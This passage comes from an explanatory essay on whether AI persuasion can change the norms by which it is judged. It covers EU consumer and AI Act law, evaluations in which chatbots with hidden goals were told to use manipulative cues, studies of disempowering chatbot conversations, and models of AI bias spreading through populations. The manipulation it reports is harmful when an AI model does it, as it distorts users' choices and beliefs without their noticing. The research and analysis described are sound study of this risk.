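The average consumer is an imaginary person who is "reasonably well-informed", fairly attentive and fairly cautious, and judges also consider this person's culture, language and social setting. The directive expressly rules out a statistical test. Judges decide for themselves how this imaginary person would typically react, so a poll in which 80% of people accepted the worried chatbot wouldn't settle the case.

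*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes how the EU's Court of Justice examined this imaginary person, the average consumer, in November 2024. The Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against unrelated risks, and customers signed both contracts at once. Italy's competition authority found that many customers believed they couldn't have one without the other. It fined the bank €4.7 million and wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect what psychologists have learned about how people really make decisions.

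The Court answered that a reasonable consumer can have cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement. But the mere risk of a bias doesn't make a practice unfair. Someone has to establish that the practice materially distorts a reasonable person's behaviour in the particular situation. Hinrichs and De Hert think this sets a rather high bar and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

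*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a legal blog post on the ruling, also reports that the Court credits consumers with any general knowledge they can reasonably be presumed to have. That presumption could change as AI spreads. Once everybody knows that shopping chatbots feign concern, a judge might decide that a reasonable consumer sees through it, and permit a practice that would have been unfair when it was new.

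Habit could also make the test stricter. If people came to trust chatbots as they trust friends, the typical customer would be easier to sway, and a judge should find distortion more readily. Customers' approval of a tactic wouldn't by itself change the result, because the legal test is whether the chatbot impaired a customer's ability to make an informed decision and so changed what she bought. She may consider the chatbot's expressions of concern fair and still buy insurance she would otherwise have declined.

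The blog post argues that judges are deciding how much protection consumers ought to have, and that they shouldn't reduce the question to an estimate of how real people behave. A court that agreed could keep the threshold fixed even as the population changed. But Hinrichs and De Hert recall the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch's warning that the law must keep adjusting its imagined person or lose touch with social reality.

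### The ban on manipulative AI

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends less on custom because it requires actual or likely significant harm, and someone who loses their savings is harmed even if the technique used on them has become normal. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban applies even if a company didn't intend to manipulate anyone.

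However, what people notice depends on their experience. According to FPF, the ban targets AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. A trick that every customer recognises may no longer fit that description, even if it still works on some of them. Or people may get so used to the trick that they stop noticing it, which would make it fit the description better than before.

The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. An inspector can check transparency against the facts, for example whether the chatbot disclosed that the website earns a commission.

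What counts as respect for autonomy can shift more easily, because someone has to decide whether feigned concern is disrespectful. That judgment could change without any change to the Act. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), so courts can depart from them and the Commission can rewrite them.

The requirement of significant harm has a drawback too. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. If AI slowly changed what millions of people accept, it might do no single person significant harm, so Article 5 might not apply.

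### Definitions and the people who apply them

Developers write their own definitions of manipulation and can revise them without legislative approval. For Google DeepMind's evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight manipulative cues after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The list reflects professional opinion, so it would stay the same even if the public came to like appeals to guilt.

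Someone still has to apply the list to actual conversations. The language model that served as judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside professors. Akbulut and colleagues then assembled a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was only 57%.

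Experts also labelled a small number of these hard cases. To compare their labels with other people's, Akbulut and colleagues used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the experts and the automated judge was 0.15, so they disagreed 85% as often as they would by chance. Agreement between the experts and the laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

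Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable, if conservative, idea of manipulation than laypeople do, but a small sample and a score of 0.15 are weak evidence for that. The hard set also left out obvious negatives, which makes disagreement more likely. Still, the written definitions evidently didn't settle borderline cases, where a change in norms would probably appear first. If future raters no longer saw an appeal to fear in the insurance chatbot's reply, a developer who adjusted its automated judge to match them would bring the new norm into the test without changing the written definition.

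Measuring outcomes doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because researchers have to compare the AI with something. In the same evaluation, a control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the AI. The table covers participants who started out neutral or already leaning toward the side the cards or the AI promoted, and shows how many moved further toward it. In these results, the AI had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

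| Topic | Read the cards | Talked to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments | 17% | 42% |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% |
| Health supplements | 58% | 50% |

The AI strengthened more people's beliefs about supplements than about investments. Yet it looks powerful compared with the investment cards and weaker than the supplement cards, which were just a few short texts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards may have been more appealing because they imitated reviews from a focus group. If AI made real reviews and advertisements more manipulative, and researchers modelled their cards on those, a chatbot would look milder even if its effect on people had not changed.

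In most comparisons, participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. A model that stays under a company's limit on persuasive effect in one population could exceed it in another, or in the same population ten years later.

### What users approve of

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to rate the chatbot from 1 to 5. In the conversations about public policy, instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of its responses that contained a manipulative cue, but hardly changed the ratings.

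| Statement about the chatbot | Hidden goal only | Also told to use manipulative cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was helpful | 4.25 | 4.24 |
| I enjoyed the conversation | 4.08 | 4.09 |
| It was balanced and objective | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Its priority was the best decision for me | 3.64 | 3.50 |

With nearly 1,200 people in each group, the 0.20 drop in the balance rating is unlikely to be chance. So participants did sense something, but the drop was only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and they rated the more manipulative version just as helpful. Both versions scored above the midpoint for balance, even though both were secretly arguing for one side. In the conversations about supplements, participants rated the version with manipulative instructions as more helpful (3.16 against 2.71), although Akbulut and colleagues didn't count how often it used the cues there.

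In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues used the user's own values to judge whether value judgements and actions were distorted, so a change in society's norms wouldn't directly change which ones they counted as distorted. Users' approval was again a poor guide, because users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up at an above-baseline rate, even where they had visibly adopted false beliefs.

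The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline in conversations where users had already acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the low rate is partly a product of the method. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers often used the user's regret as one sign of these cases, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

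Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) would score such conversations highly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which answers the preference model ranked highest. Selecting the top-ranked answers didn't reduce the share that were disempowering, or raise it much. Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour disempowering answers the way users seemed to.

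### Signs of a changing norm

One trend in the Claude data might reflect a change in what people consider normal. Among conversations users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a changing mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude and asking it for advice as they got used to it. If so, more users came to think it was normal to ask a chatbot whether to leave their husband. But Anthropic released new models during the same period, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

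Neither they nor Akbulut and colleagues asked people repeatedly over time which ways of persuading are fair, and Geber and Stahel's one-off experiment found no effect on perceived norms. So none of these studies shows that AI changes the norms of persuasion. It could still plausibly do so, if people first get used to a practice and then assume that others approve of it.

Researchers could test that mechanism with a yearly survey that shows the same people the same scenarios, including one like the insurance chatbot's reply. The survey would ask respondents how common the practice in each one is, whether most people would accept it, and whether they accept it themselves. If the mechanism is right, the answers should change in that order.

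Half the respondents would read that a human sales agent had written the reply, and the other half that a chatbot had. If acceptance rose only for the chatbot, people would have got used to AI persuasion specifically. If it rose for both, their standards for persuasion in general would have loosened, though AI need not be the cause. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots would help show whether it was, but the two groups see many of the same advertisements and talk to each other.

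The survey would also have to describe each practice in detail instead of asking whether companies should be allowed to use "manipulative" AI. People might condemn manipulation as firmly as ever while applying the word to fewer and fewer practices.

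## How far could a small AI bias spread through a population?

Experiments with chatbots measure how far AI shifts its users' opinions. Those users may then spread the change by talking to others. Nobody has tracked this process across a whole population, so estimates of its size come from mathematical models. In these models, an AI's bias may fade, settle at a modest level or take over completely. The outcome depends largely on whether people have a source of opinions that AI hasn't influenced, and how much weight they give it.

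### What AI editing does to a post

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, first tested nine language models on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, such as abortion and gun control. They told the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it.

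The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using programs that compared it with texts people had labelled. A model's bias is the score after editing minus the score before. For the main analysis, they left out any edit that moved a post to the opposite side, because the post's author would be unlikely to share the edited version.

Google's Gemma 3 12B significantly changed the average score on every topic in a set of Twitter posts. Posts about atheism became less favourable to it, while posts on every other topic became more favourable. The nine models came from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen), and the others showed similar patterns apart from a few cases with no clear bias. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, multiple models nudged posts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism,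 and away from the death penalty. A user who switched to another company's model might therefore get a similar nudge.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of these biases. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and on atheism the models gave favourable opinions when asked but tended to make other people's posts more negative.

The scores measure how closely a text resembles typical texts for or against something, so a polished post might score closer to one side because of its style rather than its stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked this by telling the models to adopt various ideologies. The biases shifted as expected, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened or reversed as the instructions became more conservative. So the scores respond to stance, although style could still account for part of the measured bias. None of the 13 topics concerned persuasion, so we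 don't know which way these models would shift a post about whether a sales tactic is fair.

### From one post to a network

To estimate what such edits could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread that researchers have tested on real groups. Everyone starts with an initial opinion and never quite lets go of it. In each round, a person's new opinion is

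new opinion = L · initial opinion + (1 − L) · average of neighbours' opinions after AI editing.

L is the person's stubbornness, and "neighbours" are the people whose posts they read, with more weight on those who influence them more. In the simplest version, the AI edits every opinion x as follows:

edited opinion = m · x + (1 − m) · v.

The AI keeps a share m of the original opinion and pulls the rest towards its neutral point, v. An opinion that already equals v does not change.

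Suppose the scale measures how likely a person is to approve of the travel website's chatbot playing on a customer's fear of falling ill abroad. The average starts at 0.5, with L = 0.2, m = 0.8 and v = 0.7. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion they express to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, a one-off bias of 0.04.

Readers then absorb some of this bias, so their next posts start from a slightly more favourable opinion, and the AI nudges those posts too. The average opinion goes from 0.500 to 0.532, 0.552 and 0.566. Each increase is 64% as large as the one before, because people keep 80% of what they absorb from others and the AI keeps 80% of what they write. The average eventually settles at 0.589, a total shift of 0.089, which is more than twice the one-off bias.

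In general,

shift = one-off bias × (1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m)).

In the example, the amplification factor is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.2. The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much total influence as they receive, which rules out celebrities with millions of followers. The AI must also edit every post, and its neutral point must never change.

The next table keeps v at 0.7 and the initial average at 0.5, and varies the other two numbers.

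| Stubbornness (L) | Share of opinion the AI keeps (m) | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 2.2 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 1.3 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 3.8 | 0.008 |

If people are stubborn enough, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The amplification factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − L) is greater than L. The last row has the largest factor but the smallest shift, because an AI that barely edits introduces very little bias to amplify.

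A shift of 0.089 can greatly affect an endorsement test decided by majority vote. A panel of 101 people drawn at random from the original population would approve of the chatbot's tactic half the time. The panel would approve about 79% of the time with the one-off bias alone, and about 96% of the time with the full shift.

Still, the shift lasts only as long as the editing. If the AI stopped, people would see their neighbours' real opinions again, and the continuing pull of their own initial opinions would bring the average back to 0.5. A researcher could discover what the AI had done by switching it off and waiting for the average to settle.

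### Who chooses the neutral point

The neutral point can be an accident of training, but a platform can also influence it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. They ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected 1,170 statements. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it.

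X's published instructions for the feature contain four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. Only one, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, had a significant effect on the imbalance. Without it, they found no significant lean either way. The sample of posts is small and covers one topic, but it shows that a company can bias what readers see with a one-sentence instruction. A company whose chatbot is being judged could, in principle, bias public discussion of its own conduct in the same way.

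### Simulations on real networks

The formula assumes a highly simplified society, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They randomly picked some users to have AI edit all their posts, estimated the effect from Gemma's actual edits, and ran each simulation for 100 rounds. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The earlier version of the study gave a slightly higher maximum, which press reports such as *AI가 글 다듬었을 뿐인데…여론까지 움직일 수 있다*, in South Korea's Segye Ilbo, put at 9.2.

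Both figures come from simulating how users influence each other, not from observing public opinion. The follower links are real, but the researchers drew each user's initial opinion and stubbornness at random. No simulated user rejected an edit or distrusted a post because it sounded like a chatbot, whereas podcasters apparently dropped "delve" for that reason. The 8.9 is also the highest ratio across many settings, and the table shows that a high ratio can go with a small shift.

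In the simulations, amplification didn't depend on the formula's strict assumptions. It also appeared when people differed in stubbornness, when some didn't use AI, and when some users had far more followers than others. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results. To know whether amplification happens in real life, researchers would have to measure how much of an edited post's slant its readers absorb and repeat in their own posts.

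### When each generation starts where the last one ended

In this model, people's initial opinions limit how far the average moves, but where those opinions come from is outside the model. People get many of them from parents, teachers and books. If AI has influenced those sources, the next generation will start with different opinions.

We can extend the example from Tsirtsis and colleagues across generations, which they do not model. With the same numbers, the final average is five ninths of the initial average plus four ninths of the AI's neutral point. Suppose each new generation takes the previous generation's final opinions as its initial ones, while the neutral point stays at 0.7. Then each generation closes four ninths of the remaining gap between the average and 0.7, so the average approaches 0.7.

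Suppose instead that every generation starts at 0.5, and that developers retrain the AI after each generation so that its neutral point matches the population's latest average. The average rises at first and then returns to 0.5. In a third case, the young inherit their elders' opinions, and developers also retrain the AI to match the population.

| Generation | Young inherit opinions, AI stays fixed | Young start afresh, AI follows people | Young inherit opinions, AI follows people |
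| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| First | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Second | 0.638 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| Third | 0.666 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
| Long run | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.589 |

In all three cases, the AI has the same bias in the first generation. The bias's later effect depends on whether new people bring in opinions from a source that AI has not influenced. In the third case, the AI and the population agree perfectly from the second generation on, so an audit comparing the two would find no bias, even though the average never returns to 0.5.

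Researchers can no longer measure the AI's effect by switching it off, either. If the AI were removed after the third generation in the first case, the average would stay at 0.666 because people now start there. A researcher who mistook this average for an unexposed baseline would conclude that the AI had changed nothing.

Most real cases probably fall in between. If half of each generation's initial opinion came from an independent source at 0.5 and the other half from its elders, and the AI's neutral point stayed at 0.7, the average would settle at about 0.62. If only a tenth came from the independent source, it would settle at about 0.68. Drawing partly on an independent source therefore limits the drift but doesn't reverse it. The independent source need not be a good one, because 0.5 is only where this population started, and the old opinion may have been a prejudice.

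### Counting the same evidence twice

In the second and third columns, the AI learns from people who have learned from it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this loop and found that it can go wrong even if the AI starts with no bias. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making new, slightly inaccurate observations. People tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result.

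Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinion. They become more confident and report this back to the AI, which treats it as new evidence in turn. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the AI's trust in each person and λ<sub>2</sub> each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. On every round trip, the weight of the old evidence is multiplied by

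(N − 1) · λ<sub>1</sub> · λ<sub>2</sub>.

If this number is below 1, recycled evidence loses weight, new observations come to outweigh it, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence outweighs the new observations. At 1.1, for example, a piece of evidence counts for nearly 14,000 times its original weight after 100 round trips. The group becomes increasingly certain of an estimate that depends heavily on its early errors.

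Lock-in can therefore occur in this model if people give too little weight to independent information, even though everyone receives new, honest evidence forever.

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, and lock-in looks almost inevitable in a population of millions if the AI trusts each person just as much however many there are. That is the model's weakest premise. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI averaged people's opinions instead, λ<sub>1</sub> would be 1 / (N − 1), and the threshold would become λ<sub>2</sub> > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, however large the population. The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the final estimate would be. With many people, early errors might largely cancel out.

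The loop has a close counterpart in AI training. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers train models on human preferences as if these were a source of truth independent of the model. Raters who have absorbed a chatbot's standards would apply them in their ratings, which the developer would then treat as independent evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in two places. First, they used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people with views taken from Reddit debates. These simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one extreme. This may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano plays a trusting person more than how people behave, especially since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

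The second source was a year of real conversations with ChatGPT, about 838,000 before filtering. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. After each of three updates to the underlying models, the trend in variety turned downwards. But over the whole year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred.

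### How quickly the AI learns from people

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, asked whether an AI that pools everyone's beliefs can help a society learn. In their model, each person receives one piece of information at the start, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of those around them with the AI's output. The AI trains only on a weighted average of people's beliefs, and it may update quickly or slowly.

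The population consists of a majority and a minority who mostly talk within their own group. This already gives the majority too much influence on what everyone ends up believing. An AI that updates quickly copies this distortion and feeds it back, while one that updates slowly reflects a longer history of beliefs and amplifies the distortion less.

Below a certain speed, a range of training weights improves learning whatever the exact degree of segregation and reliance on AI, but above it essentially no weights do. In the model, specialised AIs, each trained on the people who know a topic first-hand, always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

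The weakest premise is that no information arrives after the start, so nobody can look again and discover that the consensus is wrong, as people can in the lock-in model. The test of success is also strict, because the training weights have to work for every level of reliance on AI and for a wide range of segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the theorem covers ranges that extend to people being over 40 times as likely to connect within their group as outside it. A developer who knew the society better might find weights that work even with fast updating.

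### When people stop finding things out

AI could also weaken the independent source. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people often produce public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A software engineer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online, where thousands of others can use it. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the engineer saves an afternoon, but nobody posts the solution.

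In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Effort produces both, but people consider only their own benefit when deciding how much effort to make. AI gives them accurate advice about their own situations, so they make less effort, and general knowledge grows more slowly while old knowledge goes out of date. With less general knowledge, effort becomes less useful, so people make even less of it.

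General knowledge can eventually fall to zero if AI advice is accurate enough and people's effort is sensitive enough to its rewards. Economists call this sensitivity elasticity, and its critical value is 4, where a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third (0.9<sup>4</sup> is about 0.66). Below that value, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but some remains at any given level of accuracy.

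Nobody has shown that the real figure exceeds 4. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't measure it. It also challenges the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is probably the weakest premise now. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider AI that produces some knowledge by itself. In that case the bad outcome remains possible, but general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap, and argues that including older people would change its main results. The same objection applies to the table of generations above, which also leaves out older people.

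The model is about knowledge, but a similar process could affect norms, which depend on people arguing about cases such as a pushy salesman. If people instead ask a chatbot in private whether they have been manipulated, each may get a sensible answer while public argument declines. Raters would then have fewer shared examples to judge by.

### The "knowledge collapse" headlines

*AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, TechRadar, October 2026) reported on research that linked chatbots to a possible global knowledge collapse. Here the phrase means something different. *Narrowing the Horizon* quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. Knowledge could collapse in this sense even if people worked as hard as ever.

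The study behind the article, by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measures how varied chatbots' answers are. It doesn't model a feedback loop. The researchers asked 27 language models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims in group i, the diversity score is

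diversity = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> · ln p<sub>i</sub>).

The score is the effective number of different claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it scores about 2.6.

Every model gave less varied answers than a set of Google search results. GPT-5, the most varied model, was still at least 18.7% less varied than the search results, according to NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses*. The fear is that future models will train partly on this text and become even less varied.

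So far, the trend has gone the other way. Wright and colleagues found that newer models gave substantially more varied answers than models from three years earlier, and that letting models look up web pages also increased variety. Cawley's article itself reports that the senior author, Isabelle Augenstein, said the collapse is not happening yet. The prediction's weakest premise is that developers will do nothing to offset the narrowing effect of training on AI-written text.

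The comparison with Google is also weaker evidence against chatbots than it seems, because it shows that the web offers more variety than a chatbot does, but not how much of that variety people used to take in. The search results consisted of up to 40 web pages per topic, and hardly anyone reads 40 pages. People who search for the same thing tend to see the same few pages at the top.

### Learning from a failed copy

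Some models of the feedback loop have good outcomes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI which tracks the population's average. The simulations build on Rogers' paradox, an older result about copying. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads. But as more people copy, fewer check whether the shared belief is still true, and a population with copiers ends up doing no better than one without them.

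Letting people override the AI removed the paradox, which adding the AI alone had not done. If something they had copied didn't work, people could find the answer for themselves. This gives the population a steady supply of independent information, and people make the effort to find it only when they need it.

The remedy depends on people noticing that a copied belief has failed. People can taste the result of a chatbot's bad recipe, but if they adopt its view that playing on a customer's fear is fair, they may never get such a clear sign that the view is wrong.

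## Does it matter that the standard was shaped by what it judges?

People who have adopted a chatbot's view of what is fair will probably approve of how it treats them. A short argument concludes that their approval is then no defence of AI:

1. People's approval justifies an influence on them only if the approval is independent of that influence.
2. AI has shaped people's approval of AI's influence.
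3. So people's approval does not justify AI's influence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but AI's influence could still be acceptable. Its defenders would need another way to show that it is.

### How much influence is too much?

"Shaped" can mean anything from slight influence to complete control, and the argument works only if the word means the same degree of influence in both premises.

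If any effect at all counts as shaping, AI has probably shaped the standards that many users judge it by. But by that test, nobody's approval of anything is independent enough. For example, a patient who is glad that her doctor pressed her to stop smoking is glad partly because of the doctor's influence.

It is much more reasonable to disregard the approval only if AI had a decisive effect on it. But nobody has shown that AI has had such an effect on what people think of persuasion. Even on political opinions, most of AI's measured effect faded within months.

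So the argument fails at both extremes. Whether an intermediate version succeeds depends on which kinds of influence undermine approval. Economists had a very similar dispute about advertising more than 60 years ago.

### Galbraith and Hayek on manufactured wants

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith doubted that rich countries need ever more goods just because people want them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that companies create many of those wants, directly through advertising and indirectly because people want what their neighbours have bought.

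Galbraith imagined a man whom demons afflict each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. The man has every reason to seek out these goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Similarly, wants can't show that production is worthwhile if that production created them, because it then "only fills a void that it has itself created".

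Galbraith allowed that a society can have good reason to satisfy frivolous or even immoral wants. He objected only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it. His objection applies to a company that defends its chatbot's emotional appeals by pointing to happy users, if talking to the chatbot made them like emotional appeals.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that society produces nearly all wants, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Hayek argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature worthless, since nobody wanted novels before they existed and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy them.

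Hayek also distinguished influencing people's wants from determining them. Each company tries to win customers over, but so do its rivals, and customers also learn from one another's example. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

Hayek was right that a standard isn't discredited just because people learned it from others. But his reassurance about companies' influence depends on facts about markets that may not hold for AI. Rival sellers offset each other only if they influence people in different directions, but language models from several companies tended to nudge people's posts about political topics in the same direction. Other customers can offset AI's influence only if AI hasn't influenced them too.

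The literature example also leaves out that approval matters in an endorsement test because it is evidence about the influence. A reader, by contrast, enjoys a novel just as much wherever the taste for novels came from.

### When approval is evidence

How much approval tells us depends on how likely people would have been to approve of an unfair influence. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the influence is fair, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approve if fair) / P(approve if unfair).

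The table applies the rule to three groups of raters, with invented numbers. Before anyone votes, the influence is equally likely to be fair or unfair.

| Raters | Approve if fair | Approve if unfair | Approval multiplies the odds by | Chance that it is fair, given approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has not influenced them | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| AI has made them lenient | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
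| AI has taught them to spot tricks | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

AI has influenced both the lenient raters and the raters who can spot tricks. It has made the lenient raters' approval nearly useless as evidence, but approval from raters who can spot tricks is better evidence than approval from people AI never influenced. Requiring raters to be completely independent of AI is therefore a mistake. Approval is evidence that an influence is acceptable to the extent that people would have withheld their approval if it weren't.

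A related problem arises with nudges, which change how a choice is presented to steer people without forbidding anything. A common defence of a nudge is that it makes people better off by their own judgment. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, points out that people would sometimes be content with the results of either of two nudges, because the nudge itself produces the preference. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same with life-changing experiences. People might be happy whichever option they chose, so their own judgment doesn't settle which choice was better. In the formula, approval that would follow either way multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

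All this assumes that fairness is more than what people approve of. Some would say instead that a society's approval makes a way of persuading fair, much as card players make a house rule valid by agreeing to it. On that view, approval is permission rather than evidence of fairness, and we need to know when permission counts.

### Williams's test

The philosopher Bernard Williams asked this question about political power. Rulers often point out that their subjects accept them. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) holds that such acceptance doesn't count if the rulers' coercive power produced it. Williams called this principle sound, but said the difficulty is deciding what "produced by" means.

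Williams (2002), in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness*, explains why the principle can't rule out every belief that someone's power has caused. He describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction". Many children learn geography because they have to be at school. A good teacher makes the compulsion unnecessary, but does so by persuading them, which is also a kind of power.

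The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had proposed a different standard: what people would agree on in a discussion free of improper power. Williams objected that nobody can define improper power in general terms before the discussion starts. His own test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

He illustrated the test with a society whose lower classes believe that its hierarchy is just. They come to see that they believe this only because instructors from the upper class taught them to. They then realise that the instructors' authority depends on the hierarchy being just, and that the instructors, given their position, would teach this whether or not it was true. The teaching then gives them no reason to believe it.

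Geography passes the same test. Teachers have no obvious motive to invent rivers, and pupils learn roughly how someone could check.

The same steps can be adapted to chatbots:

1. Chatbots persuade people in ways that are basically fair.
2. We believe this only because chatbots have got us used to how they persuade.
3. Chatbots are a good guide to fair persuasion only if they already treat us fairly.
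4. Companies train chatbots to win approval, which would explain our belief whether or not it is true.

Anyone who accepts the last three statements loses the reason they had for believing the first. They may still find a better one.

The word "only" in the second statement is hard to justify. Most adults learned what flattery and bullying are long before they used a chatbot, so AI is at most one of several sources of their views.

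Williams himself raised the further problem of whose standards people should use when they reflect on how a belief arose. If they use all their present beliefs, almost any belief will pass the test. Users who find flattery normal may learn how they came to feel that way and still see nothing wrong with it. If we give them an outsider's standards instead, those standards decide the result and the test adds little. Williams's answer was to imagine people starting from their own beliefs and criticising them step by step. This is sensible, but it doesn't let us predict what a given group would end up believing.

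People can also drop a sound belief because its origin embarrasses them. Someone who learned from a chatbot that a charity's letter was misleading might abandon this correct view when they remember where it came from. Williams required people to understand the origin properly, which should include seeing that the chatbot's argument was good.

In *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, Prinz and Rossi (2017) doubt that the test is as free of outside moral assumptions as Williams wanted. When he calls a system that fails it unjust, he seems to rely on an ideal of autonomy. A user who doesn't mind taking their standards from a chatbot might not share that ideal. To avoid this problem, *Critical Responsiveness* develops a version of Williams's approach that evaluates legitimacy from a social-scientific description without moral commitments.

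Finally, chatbots differ from governments in an important way, since they don't coerce anyone and users can close the window. But Williams was also concerned with freedom from the "unrecognized power of another", and being able to close the window does little to protect people from influence they don't notice. In the autocomplete experiments, most people denied that the biased program had affected their views.

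### Getting used to what you can't avoid

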